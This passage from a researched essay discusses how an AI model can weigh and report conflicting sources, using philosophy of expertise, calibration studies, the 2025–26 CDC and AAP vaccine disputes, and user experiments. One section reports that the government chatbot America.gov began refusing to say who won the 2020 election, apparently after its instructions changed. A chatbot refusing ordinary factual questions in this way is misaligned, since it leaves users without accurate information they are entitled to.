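Declining makes sense only if a report has negative value and no answer's probability of being correct reaches c/(1 + c). This will be rare. For example, someone who has taken too many painkillers and asks for the maximum safe dose may rely on the higher of two conflicting figures. The assistant should send them to a poison center without giving either figure. Declining also doesn't spare the user a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor whose colleagues can't say whether surgery or medication is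 better for a patient. She can suspend judgment, but the patient goes without surgery while she does.

The formula applies to both open adjudication and silent resolution, but c is usually smaller when the assistant is open about the conflict, because the user may catch a mistake before acting on it. If this reduces c from 9 to 4, the threshold falls from 94% to 88%. An assistant can therefore adjudicate openly in some cases where it shouldn't resolve the conflict silently. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests for this openness in conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge. It records which answer the model gave and, separately, whether the answer or reasoning mentioned the conflict.

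An assistant often doesn't know how the user will use the answer, so it can't estimate r or c well. A report with a view is then a good default. If the assistant writes that 1284 is somewhat more likely and explains why, the quiz writer can use that year, and the council can see that it needs to investigate further.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Reporting a contradiction does little to help users who have no way of choosing between the sources. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinion on the subject to judge them by. The table lists the five kinds of evidence he considers, the main difficulty each poses for a novice, and what an assistant could do about it.

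| Evidence | Difficulty for a novice | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The novice can't judge most of the premises | Read both in full and check whether each side answers the other's points |
| Agreement from other experts | They may all follow the same leader | Find out who relied on whom |
| Credentials and ratings | They depend on the judgment of people in the same field | Check whether they cover the exact question |
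| Interests and biases | A whole field can share a bias | Look up who paid for the work |
| Track record | The novice can rarely get hold of it | Search for earlier claims and compare them with what happened |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because claims that only an expert can judge today may become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

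Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes make a justified choice, but that they may lack the evidence to do so. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Other philosophers doubt that novices would use such evidence well even if they had it, because the people who need it most, those who already hold a wrong opinion, are the least likely to apply it correctly.

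An assistant with a search engine is in a much better position than the juror to evaluate experts. If it reports only that two experts disagree, it leaves the user with the problem Goldman describes, although it could have done much of the evaluation itself. It should at least pass on the clues that a novice can use, such as who funded a study or whose earlier predictions came true.

How far the assistant should go beyond this depends on what kind of expert it is. Goldman distinguishes experts in the strong sense, who know many of the right answers in a field, from experts in the weak sense, who know the evidence and what the leading researchers think of it but may be wrong about the answers. A language model that has read most of a field's publications may well be an expert only in the weak sense. It can then give an excellent report, but it needs further evidence that its own judgments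 are reliable before it adjudicates.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to this approach, separates judging the issue from judging the people who testify about it. Novices are unlikely to judge the issue well because they lack the experts' training, but an assistant may be able to. If two papers conflict because one contains a statistical error, an assistant that can find the error doesn't need to compare the researchers' credentials.

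Users have the same problem when they decide whether to trust the assistant. Goldman suggests that a quick, smooth reply to an opponent's points may be a sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can give the same impression. Such a reply is an even weaker sign when it comes from a language model, which can write a fluent defense of either 1284 or 1312.

### Whether equals should split the difference

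Philosophers have also debated what people should do when they disagree with a peer, meaning someone who is about as likely as they are to be right. In the standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. According to the equal weight view, the best-known conciliatory position, each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't mean they should average the answers and believe the share is $44.

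One argument for this view compares people to thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75 degrees, it would be silly to believe the first just because you are holding it. Another argument is that people who favored their own answers would end up with an inflated opinion of themselves. If you considered yourself 70% likely to be right in every disagreement with your friend, after enough disagreements you would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any answers.

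An assistant could make this mistake on a large scale if it counted every clash between its memory and a document as a probable error in the document. It would soon conclude, without independent evidence, that documents are unreliable. A developer who estimates how often documents are right, as Pham and Tran's system requires, must therefore check them against something other than the model's answers.

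On steadfast views, people can sometimes reasonably keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. One argument is that a peer's belief isn't additional evidence. If your friend formed an opinion from the same bill you read, counting both the bill and the opinion would count the bill twice. Others argue that people have private evidence, such as an insight they can't put into words. Defenders of equal weight reply that the peer may have private evidence too.

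Thomas Kelly (2011) takes a position between the two in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On his total evidence view, both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count. He objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant as soon as people compare opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 30% for some claim, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, the equal weight view counts their 80% confidence as reasonable despite their mistakes. Kelly accepts that peers' opinions deserve equal weight when they are the only evidence available.

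The total evidence view seems the most useful of these for an assistant. If the assistant has only two dates from equally reliable registers, it should give each a probability of about 50% and report both. Once it can examine the charter and the local history of 1874, it should give the quality of that evidence more weight than the fact that each register accepted it. An assistant that always treated the registers as equals would report every conflict between them, however clear the evidence became.

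The assistant may also disagree with its user. The equal weight view applies to peers, so it doesn't require an assistant that knows more than its user to move halfway toward the user's opinion. But the user could be Elmsted's archivist, and the assistant often can't tell. The encyclopedia suggests that people who can't judge who is in the better position should respond as they would to a peer. An assistant can usually do better by asking for the user's reason. "I always thought it was 1312" should hardly change the assistant's estimate, but "the charter is a forgery, and here is the report" should change it a lot, whoever the user is.

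### When the probabilities are wrong

All these thresholds assume that the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, so that answers it considers 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. On GRACE, the probabilities in Pham and Tran's system were off by only about 3 percentage points on average with Qwen. On ClashEval, a collection of questions with mostly altered documents, the same system gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. They had trained it on short facts from a database, and it did not generalize well to ordinary text.

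Calibration doesn't transfer well between models either. Pham and Tran used the network they had trained on Qwen's notes to judge Llama's. The rate of false notes stated with confidence was about 10%, compared with about 27% if every note had been stated that way. Retraining the network on Llama's own notes lowered the rate to about 2%. A developer who updates a model should therefore test its calibration again.

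Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure isn't reliable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that such prompts fail with small models when the retrieved text is misleading, which is when abstaining matters most.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the stakes are high. Suppose an assistant is 95% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time. With c = 1, answering earns 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.4 for a report. With c = 9, answering loses 1 point on average, even though 95% confidence is above the threshold for answering.

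The best reply to this objection is that the value of reporting depends much less on the assistant's probabilities than the value of adjudicating does. Knowing what each source contains is useful to the user even if the assistant's own estimate is badly off. The assistant should therefore report when the stakes are high and nobody has tested its calibration on similar questions.

A threshold can also help when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. On ClashEval, abstaining below 50% improved scores by 1.3 to 34.6 points over always answering, depending on the model and the assumed reliability of the documents. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to raise the threshold rather than remove it.

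### Conflicts over values

The formula also assumes that one answer is right. Suppose two clinics agree that an operation relieves knee pain in 70% of patients and leaves 5% with lasting numbness, but one recommends it and the other doesn't. They may differ only on how bad numbness is compared with pain. If so, no further study would show which is right, and it would make little sense for an assistant to say the first is 65% likely to be correct.

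The assistant can usually deal with this by separating the facts from the values. It should adjudicate the facts if the evidence is good enough, and report the difference in values. In this example, it can give the two percentages without hedging, explain that the clinics weigh them differently, and ask which outcome the user would mind more. Treating the whole question as a matter of opinion would risk false balance, which means presenting two positions as evenly supported when the evidence strongly favors one.

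The assistant's decision still depends on values, because c is a value judgment. An assistant that answers at 65% has assumed that a mistake would not be very bad for this user. It can base that assumption on what the user has said about their situation, and be more cautious when it knows nothing, but it may still guess wrong. If it states the assumption ("for a quiz, I'd use 1284"), the user can correct it.

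### One choice repeated millions of times

The formula treats each answer separately, but one model may give the same answer to millions of people. Suppose a million people ask a question on which the assistant is 80% likely to be right. If each person instead asked a different adviser, equally reliable and making mistakes independently, about 200,000 people would get a wrong answer, and many of them would find out when they compared it with other people's. With one model that always gives the same answer, there is an 80% chance that everyone is right and a 20% chance that everyone is wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is the same, but people couldn't discover the mistake by comparing answers.

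The repetition can also look like confirmation. Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He shows that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Even someone who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims adds nothing if they are equally likely to repeat true and false ones. If a thousand people put an assistant's answer on their websites without checking it, there is still only one source. But an assistant that later finds those pages in a search and counts them as independent will become more confident in its own earlier answer.

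In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about followers is not always true. It may fail when followers chose their leader carefully. If many people use an assistant because they have checked its answers, their number is some evidence that it is reliable. But this is evidence about the assistant as a whole, and it can't be counted again each time one of them repeats an answer.

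If an assistant varied its answers so that not everyone made the same mistake, users would be worse off on average. Suppose it considers one answer 80% likely to be right and the other 20%. If everyone gets the likelier answer, each user has an 80% chance of a right answer. If only 80% of users get it and the rest get the other answer, the average chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The assistant would also be knowingly giving some people the answer it considers less likely.

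Open adjudication is a better solution. The assistant gives everyone its best answer and mentions the one it rejected, so anyone with evidence for the rejected answer can recognize a mistake. A single model then has an advantage over a million separate advisers, because its developer can correct the answer for everyone at once.

Having many users does not by itself raise the threshold if the harm from wrong answers simply adds up across users, because the benefits of right answers add up too. But some mistakes do more harm per person when many people make them at once. If one farmer plants the wrong variety of wheat on an assistant's advice, the neighbors can still sell their own harvest, but if every farmer in a region does, there may be a shortage. For questions like this, a developer should set c higher than the harm to any one user would justify.

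## Official guidance that conflicts with other authorities

Most people would accept a national health agency as an authority on vaccines, and an assistant can follow it on most questions. But in the winter of 2025–26, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) broke twice with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional association of American pediatricians. In November, the CDC began to suggest on its website that vaccines might cause autism. In January, it cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child.

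Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and the evidence is strong enough for an assistant to say openly which authority is right. But which vaccines every child should get depends partly on how people weigh small risks against cost and inconvenience, so the assistant should report what each authority recommends and why.

### Whether vaccines cause autism

The CDC's website used to state, without qualification, that vaccines do not cause autism. On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced the page with one that calls this statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not excluded a link with infant vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, told FactCheck.org that this was a "common-sense update" in line with transparency and "gold standard science" (*Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*).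 Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that there is no link, and that independent researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people.

The new page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose committee vote Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had needed for his confirmation. An assistant that retrieves only one passage of the page could therefore find either answer. The wording about evidence was still online in July 2026, when the blogger Pezzulo (2026) quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*.

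Taken literally, both sides could be right. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" is true of any imaginable cause of autism. But studies can limit how large an effect could be. Suppose researchers compare 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 similar unvaccinated ones and find autism in 2% of each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.055 percentage points, so the vaccine is unlikely to cause autism in more than about one child in 1,800. A parent who asks about autism wants to know whether there is reason to worry, not whether the effect is exactly zero. The CDC now tells this parent that the old reassurance has no evidence behind it, which does contradict the other authorities.

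The CDC makes four main arguments on the page, and the researchers whom FactCheck.org interviewed had an answer to each.

| Argument on the CDC's page | Reply |
|---|---|
| No studies show that seven vaccines given in the first year don't cause autism | Researchers have studied most of them in some way, though not always individually |
| The evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is only observational | A randomized trial would have to withhold a vaccine that is known to protect children |
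| A 2014 study found a correlation between autism and aluminum in vaccines | It compared trends over time, not individual children, which is the weakest kind of epidemiological evidence |
| A figure in the supplement to a 2025 Danish study shows a higher risk of one autism-related diagnosis | The study covered more than 1.2 million children and found no association overall |

The reply about the Danish study is easy to check with arithmetic. The editor of the journal that published the study pointed out that its secondary analyses involved over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 27 of them should look significant even if aluminum has no effect. Picking one of these and ignoring the main result is a clear error, and an assistant can recognize it without being an expert on autism.

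The argument about the seven vaccines is the best of the four, because nobody has tested each one separately. But researchers did test the specific reasons people gave for suspecting them, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminum, and the number of proteins and sugars in the vaccines, and found no link to autism. If a vaccine did cause autism, it would have to be in some way that all these studies missed.

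Source criticism also gives reasons to treat the CDC's new position as weak evidence. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he took charge of HHS, and former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that the agency's career staff were not involved in the change. HHS would probably have changed the page whether or not vaccines cause autism, so the change barely affects the probability that they do. A new study that found a link would carry more weight, but *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of one by August.

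The evidence is therefore more than strong enough for an assistant to commit to an answer, even with a child's health at stake. It could write: "No. Large studies in several countries have found no link. Since November 2025, the CDC has said that studies haven't ruled one out, but it cites no new study that found one." The assistant should mention the CDC because many parents will have seen or heard about the page and might otherwise think the assistant didn't know about it.

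It would be presumptuous for an assistant to overrule a public health agency on its own impression, but here it relies on published studies that anyone can look up, and it agrees with what the CDC itself used to say. It can also still trust the CDC in general. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the agency for information, and that some now write their own. This is understandable, since a busy doctor can't check every page. But an assistant can judge the agency one statement at a time, and the autism page is little evidence about whether the CDC's weekly count of measles cases is accurate.

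### Which vaccines every child should get

On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating all children against to 11. Later that month, the AAP published a schedule that covers 18 (CBS News, *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*). Both lists include measles, polio, whooping cough and chickenpox. The AAP's also includes hepatitis A and B, influenza, rotavirus, meningococcal disease and RSV, a virus that infects the airways. The CDC mostly advised these vaccines for children at high risk, or left the decision to parents and their doctor.

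HHS said that the shorter schedule still protects children against serious diseases and aligns US guidance "with international norms". The AAP replied that the changes depart from longstanding medical evidence, and that its own schedule reflects "the specific disease risks and health care delivery in the United States". They disagree mainly about whether a schedule that works in other countries would also work in the US.

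Conflicts between official guidance and other authorities are partly factual, as in the dispute over when to vaccinate babies against hepatitis B, which can damage the liver for life. For more than 30 years, the CDC recommended a first dose within 24 hours of birth. In December 2025, its advisory panel voted to delay that dose until the age of two months if the mother tests negative for the virus. An early dose protects babies whose mother had a false negative or who catch the virus from someone else at home. Data can show how many such babies there are in the US, but not how many healthy newborns should get an injection to protect one of them.

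The assistant should again separate the facts from the values, but it can report both recommendations without treating the two organizations as equals. It should tell a parent that the CDC made the January cut without consulting its own expert panel, and that the AAP's president, Andrew Racine, says no new evidence justifies significant changes. It should also mention that the AAP is suing HHS over these changes, which gives the AAP a stake in the dispute. If the assistant has looked at the evidence for a particular vaccine and finds one side's case much stronger, it can say so as its own view.

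The federal schedule influences insurance coverage, school requirements and what doctors do, so a parent who hears only about the AAP's schedule won't understand why a pharmacy or a school is following another one. This supports reporting the official reasons for the cut, even if they are weak. Critics could object that presenting those reasons makes the cut seem more respectable than it is. The objection has some force, because "international norms" is not a medical finding.

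### Which schedule is in force

The conflict between 18 and 11 is also out of date. On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cut and set aside the votes of the CDC's advisory panel under Kennedy, including those on hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government did not appeal those parts of the order. The October 6 hearing concerned only Murphy's decision to bar 13 of Kennedy's appointees from the panel, which had not met since the ruling.

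President Trump has tried to revive the cut in other ways. On May 29, he ordered the CDC to align its schedule with an assessment that favors fewer vaccines, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. On August 10, he signed another order, which also calls for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, quotes legal and medical experts who doubt that the order will change anything directly, because an executive order is not a law and the CDC sets the schedule through a separate legal process. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that states increasingly set their own policies. A group of states is also suing over the cut, and a federal judge in California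 let their case go ahead, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

According to Mosbergen, the federal schedule in August was therefore the one from July 2025, which had routine vaccines for 16 diseases, much closer to the AAP's 18. One real difference is COVID-19: the AAP recommends the vaccine for all children between 6 and 23 months, while the CDC leaves the decision to families and doctors if the child is healthy. The rest of the gap may come from how the diseases were counted. Mosbergen's list of the vaccines that the CDC tried to drop omits meningococcal disease, which CBS News includes. An assistant should open both schedules and compare them vaccine by vaccine rather than subtract one journalist's total from another's.

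An assistant that skipped the date check would tell parents that the CDC no longer recommends the hepatitis B vaccine for all babies, and would cite a genuine CDC announcement. Murphy's ruling that the CDC acted unlawfully by leaving out its panel corrects this error, but it doesn't settle how many vaccines are best for a child. An assistant should therefore use the ruling to explain which schedule applies, not as evidence that the AAP is right.

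The position could change again soon, since the appeals court may let Kennedy rebuild the panel. Mogensen reports in *Trump administration quietly signals possible changes coming to childhood vaccine schedule* that HHS also asked for public comments in August on how it should categorize vaccines. An assistant should look up the current position each time instead of relying on its training.

### A chatbot that uses only government sources

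On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages it used. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, a federal agency, operates the chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources".

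Restricting a chatbot to government sources works well for many questions. The government decides what a passport costs, so its page is the best source, and the restriction keeps out scams and outdated copies. It works less well for health. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics. It got some things right and others wrong. Gounder notes that the health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Such a system can give a wrong answer without the model making a mistake. A chatbot that faithfully summarized the CDC's autism page would mislead a parent, even though every citation would be correct.

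Limiting a chatbot to official government sources removes one side of a conflict between the government and outside experts before the model starts to write, without resolving the conflict. The American Academy of Pediatrics' vaccine schedule is not an official government source, so a chatbot that follows the rule can't cite it. The effect on the user is the same as if the model had silently picked a side, except that the developer made the choice in advance for every question. Training the model to report conflicts helps little, because the documents it is given may not contain any. The model may still know from training that pediatricians disagree with the CDC, but the rule discourages it from using that knowledge.

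The restriction also makes the remaining sources less independent. If HHS changes its position, several of its agencies may change their pages to match, and five pages that agree would be no stronger evidence than one. Government sources can still conflict. A court order can contradict a CDC announcement, and the heading of the autism page contradicts the text below it.

The chatbot's political answers show that official sources can also contradict the people in charge. On launch day, users asked it whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won. It replied that federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The next day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of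 past elections". But it still used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

Stan cites an Associated Press report that the refusals started on launch day, while Trump was still speaking, but The Straits Times places the change a day later. Both accounts may be right. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, reports that the chatbot refused to tell her who won the 2020 election when she asked on the morning of September 30, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. The wording of the question sometimes affected the response too. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, she was getting real answers again.

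The official records of the 2020 election presumably didn't change overnight, so something else must be the cause. The administration may have changed the chatbot's instructions. A former government technology official told Lotz that there could also be harmless reasons: the question may be near the limit of what the models classify as too political, Gemini and Grok may handle it differently, or some users may have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because it has not published the instructions. A list of permitted sources is therefore not enough to predict whether or how a chatbot will answer.

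An official source is a good check on politicians only as long as politicians can't easily edit it. The chatbot could contradict the president on elections and inflation because officials had compiled the records by established procedures and nobody had rewritten them, but HHS did rewrite the autism page.

### False balance

If an assistant answers a question about vaccines and autism with one paragraph on the studies and one on the CDC's doubts, then says the debate continues, the reader will think the evidence is roughly equal on both sides, even if each sentence is accurate. Journalists have long struggled with this problem, called false balance, because giving each side equal space looks fair and protects them from accusations of bias.

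In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how presenting both sides affects readers, using news articles about whether vaccines cause autism. People randomly assigned to an article with claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. That belief seemed to explain their uncertainty. An assistant that mentions the CDC's position should therefore make clear where most experts stand.

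The rules that developers use to grade answers can encourage false balance. The benchmark by Cattan and colleagues requires neutrality on contested questions. A grader who classified the autism question as contested because a CDC page and an AAP statement disagree would therefore mark down the correct answer. The same answer would pass under the rules of Mishra and colleagues.

Developers who worry about false balance can also overcorrect by training a model to treat every departure from expert opinion as misinformation. The model might then present one vaccine schedule as the only reasonable one, even though wealthy countries with good health care recommend different ones, and parents would not learn that they have a real choice. A majority of experts is a much weaker reason to favor one side when both sides agree on the evidence and differ only in how they value the outcomes.

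### What audits of chatbots have found

Chatbots performed poorly in the best-known audit of their health answers, published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

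The study that CIDRAP reported under the headline *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* tested chatbots on subjects where misinformation is common, using questions deliberately phrased to lead them toward bad advice. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users get bad answers, so such headlines are misleading. The chatbots are also almost two years old by now.

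Results from newer tests are more mixed, but none of these tests repeats the same questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Lancet study from January 2026 in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half. The newspaper adds that companies have since updated many of the models. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots rejected most of the false stories that foreign governments had spread. The AI summaries at the top of search results also rejected most of them, but did less well than the chatbots.

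Neither of these two later tests covers an official body that departs from expert consensus. Such a case may well be harder for a model than a fabricated claim or a foreign rumor, because it is normally right to prefer government agencies to most other sources, and Schuster and colleagues found that preference in most of the models they tested. Gounder's 37 questions come closer, but they concern a chatbot that has to rely on the official body.

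### Published rules on due weight

Several organizations have published rules on how much weight to give competing positions. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent all significant views in reliable sources "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint". Views held by small minorities get little or no space, and editors may not present a fringe theory as equal to mainstream scholarship. This normally works well in medicine, where Wikipedia's sourcing guideline ranks statements by national expert bodies among the best sources.

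The CDC's new page is a problem for this approach because it comes from the kind of body the approach relies on. The policy leaves editors to decide whether the CDC is still a reliable source on autism, and they usually do so through discussion that can take weeks, while an assistant has to answer in seconds. A claim can also become more prominent without any new evidence, as happened when hundreds of newspapers wrote about the CDC's change. Editors can deal with this by describing the change as a political event, not a scientific finding, and an assistant can do the same.

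In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI instead asks the assistant to allocate attention "proportionally to the level of evidential support". For the autism question, this is better than going by prominence, because the CDC's page added publicity but no evidence. However, OpenAI doesn't specify who judges the level of support when an official body claims that the evidence is weaker than experts think. The rule is also hard to apply to the vaccine schedule, because evidence can show how many hospital stays a vaccine prevents, but not whether that number is large enough to justify recommending it.

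Anthropic comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behavior it wants from the model, asks for balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. It adds that this doesn't excuse "false balance", and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic has also told Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even if official scientific or government bodies take a different position. Together, these instructions support resolving the contradiction about autism and reporting the one about the schedule. But they don't define "clear", and the CDC now disputes whether the evidence is clear, so a cautious model could treat the CDC's page as proof that the question is open.

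Developers could reduce this uncertainty with a more specific rule. When an official body changes its position, the assistant would have to check whether the body cites new evidence and tell the user what it found. The check takes one or two searches and doesn't require the assistant to judge anyone's motives. Under the same rule, if the CDC based a change on a large and careful new study, the assistant should take the change seriously, even if most experts still held the old view.

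## Wording the answer so that a user can act on it

A single search page can give people contradictory advice. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) looked at questions about pregnancy and baby care for which Google showed both an AI-written summary and an extract from a website. The two contradicted each other in 32% to 41% of cases, depending on whether the comparison covered the whole text or only the highlighted part. One pair disagreed about whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese. Adding a condition would probably have resolved that disagreement, since health agencies generally allow feta made from pasteurized milk. When the conflict is real and the assistant has decided to report it, the user needs more than an added condition.

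### The parts of a conflict report

A report that someone can act on has five parts, in this order:

1. the answer, or the answer the assistant leans towards
2. who disagrees, by name, and what each source contains
3. why they probably differ
4. how confident the assistant is
5. what would change the answer, or what the user should do in the meantime

With this order, a user in a hurry can stop after the first sentence. If the assistant doesn't lean toward any answer, it should open with the disagreement instead of inventing a preference. The third part can be an admission that nobody knows, as with the neutron's lifetime. The last part is easy to forget, but people often have to act before anyone settles the question, as Elmsted's council did with its monument.

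Suppose a woman asks whether her 70-year-old mother, who lives at home, should take calcium and vitamin D to prevent a hip fracture. The two reviews described earlier disagree about this. The table shows four answers and what the daughter might wrongly believe after reading each.

| Response | Answer | Possible false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Silent resolution | "No. Calcium and vitamin D don't prevent hip fractures." | The research agrees, and the answer is the same for everyone. |
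| Bare list of views | "Experts disagree. A 2016 review found 30% fewer hip fractures. A 2017 review found no reduction." | Both reviews apply equally to her mother, so it's a coin toss. |
| Open adjudication | "No. I'm relying on a 2017 review of people living at home, which found no reduction. A 2016 review found 30% fewer hip fractures, but it included nursing home residents." | The question is settled for people who live at home. |
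| Report with a lean | "Probably not, but two reviews disagree. A 2017 review of people living at home found no reduction in hip fractures. A 2016 review found 30% fewer, but it included nursing home residents, who are more often short of vitamin D. That may be why they differ. I'm only moderately confident, because a reduction of up to 15% would still fit the 2017 result. The answer could change if she has osteoporosis or low vitamin D, so ask her doctor, and don't stop anything already prescribed." | Nursing homes are the proven cause of the disagreement, if she overlooks the "may". |

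The silent answer and the open adjudication give the same advice. But if the mother later moves to a nursing home, only a daughter who read the open adjudication will have a reason to ask again. She will also understand why a doctor who has read the 2016 review might recommend the supplements.

The bare list looks the most neutral, but it doesn't tell her that one review fits her mother better, which is the most useful information the assistant has. She might conclude that the true reduction is about 15%, halfway between the two reviews' figures, although neither review found that. The report with a lean avoids both problems. It is much longer than the silent answer, but if she reads only its first sentence, she still learns that the reviews disagree.

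### A contradiction can make users doubt a wrong answer

Some evidence suggests that people notice contradictions and use them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual yes/no questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's.

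| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants agree with Theta more, whether it was right or not. Sources were more helpful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

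Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. An assistant that hides a contradiction may therefore keep some users from doubting a wrong answer.

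This evidence is only suggestive. The team registered the analysis in advance but didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. The contradictions were also within one answer, not between two sources. Participants still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that contained a contradiction.

Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Part of this gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. Links are worth including, but an assistant can't count on users reading the linked pages.

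### Showing a disagreement may change nothing

The most discouraging result comes from a November 2026 experiment on used cars. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave them overall advice based on photos and technical data. Half also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photos and the data.

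| | Separate conclusions hidden | Separate conclusions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and data agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Photos and data agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photos and data disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Photos and data disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree had practically no effect.

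However, the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photos and data agreed, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a disagreement. The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a disagreement that did predict mistakes, although participants couldn't have known that this one didn't. The result for agreement is more worrying because both conclusions came from the same model, so their agreement was weak confirmation at best. An assistant should be careful with phrases like "several sources confirm this", and avoid them if the sources may have copied one another.

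People seem to have used contradictions in one experiment but not in the other, perhaps because the contradictions gave them different kinds of information. Someone who reads that skin is 64% water and the lungs are 83% can see which answer is wrong, but someone who reads that the photos suggest a fair price and the data suggest a high one learns only that one of them must be mistaken. If this is the reason, telling users "the county register cites no document" should help them more than telling them "official registers disagree". Mishra, Holstein and colleagues make the related suggestion that systems explain the conflict itself instead of giving a separate case for each side, but they didn't test it.

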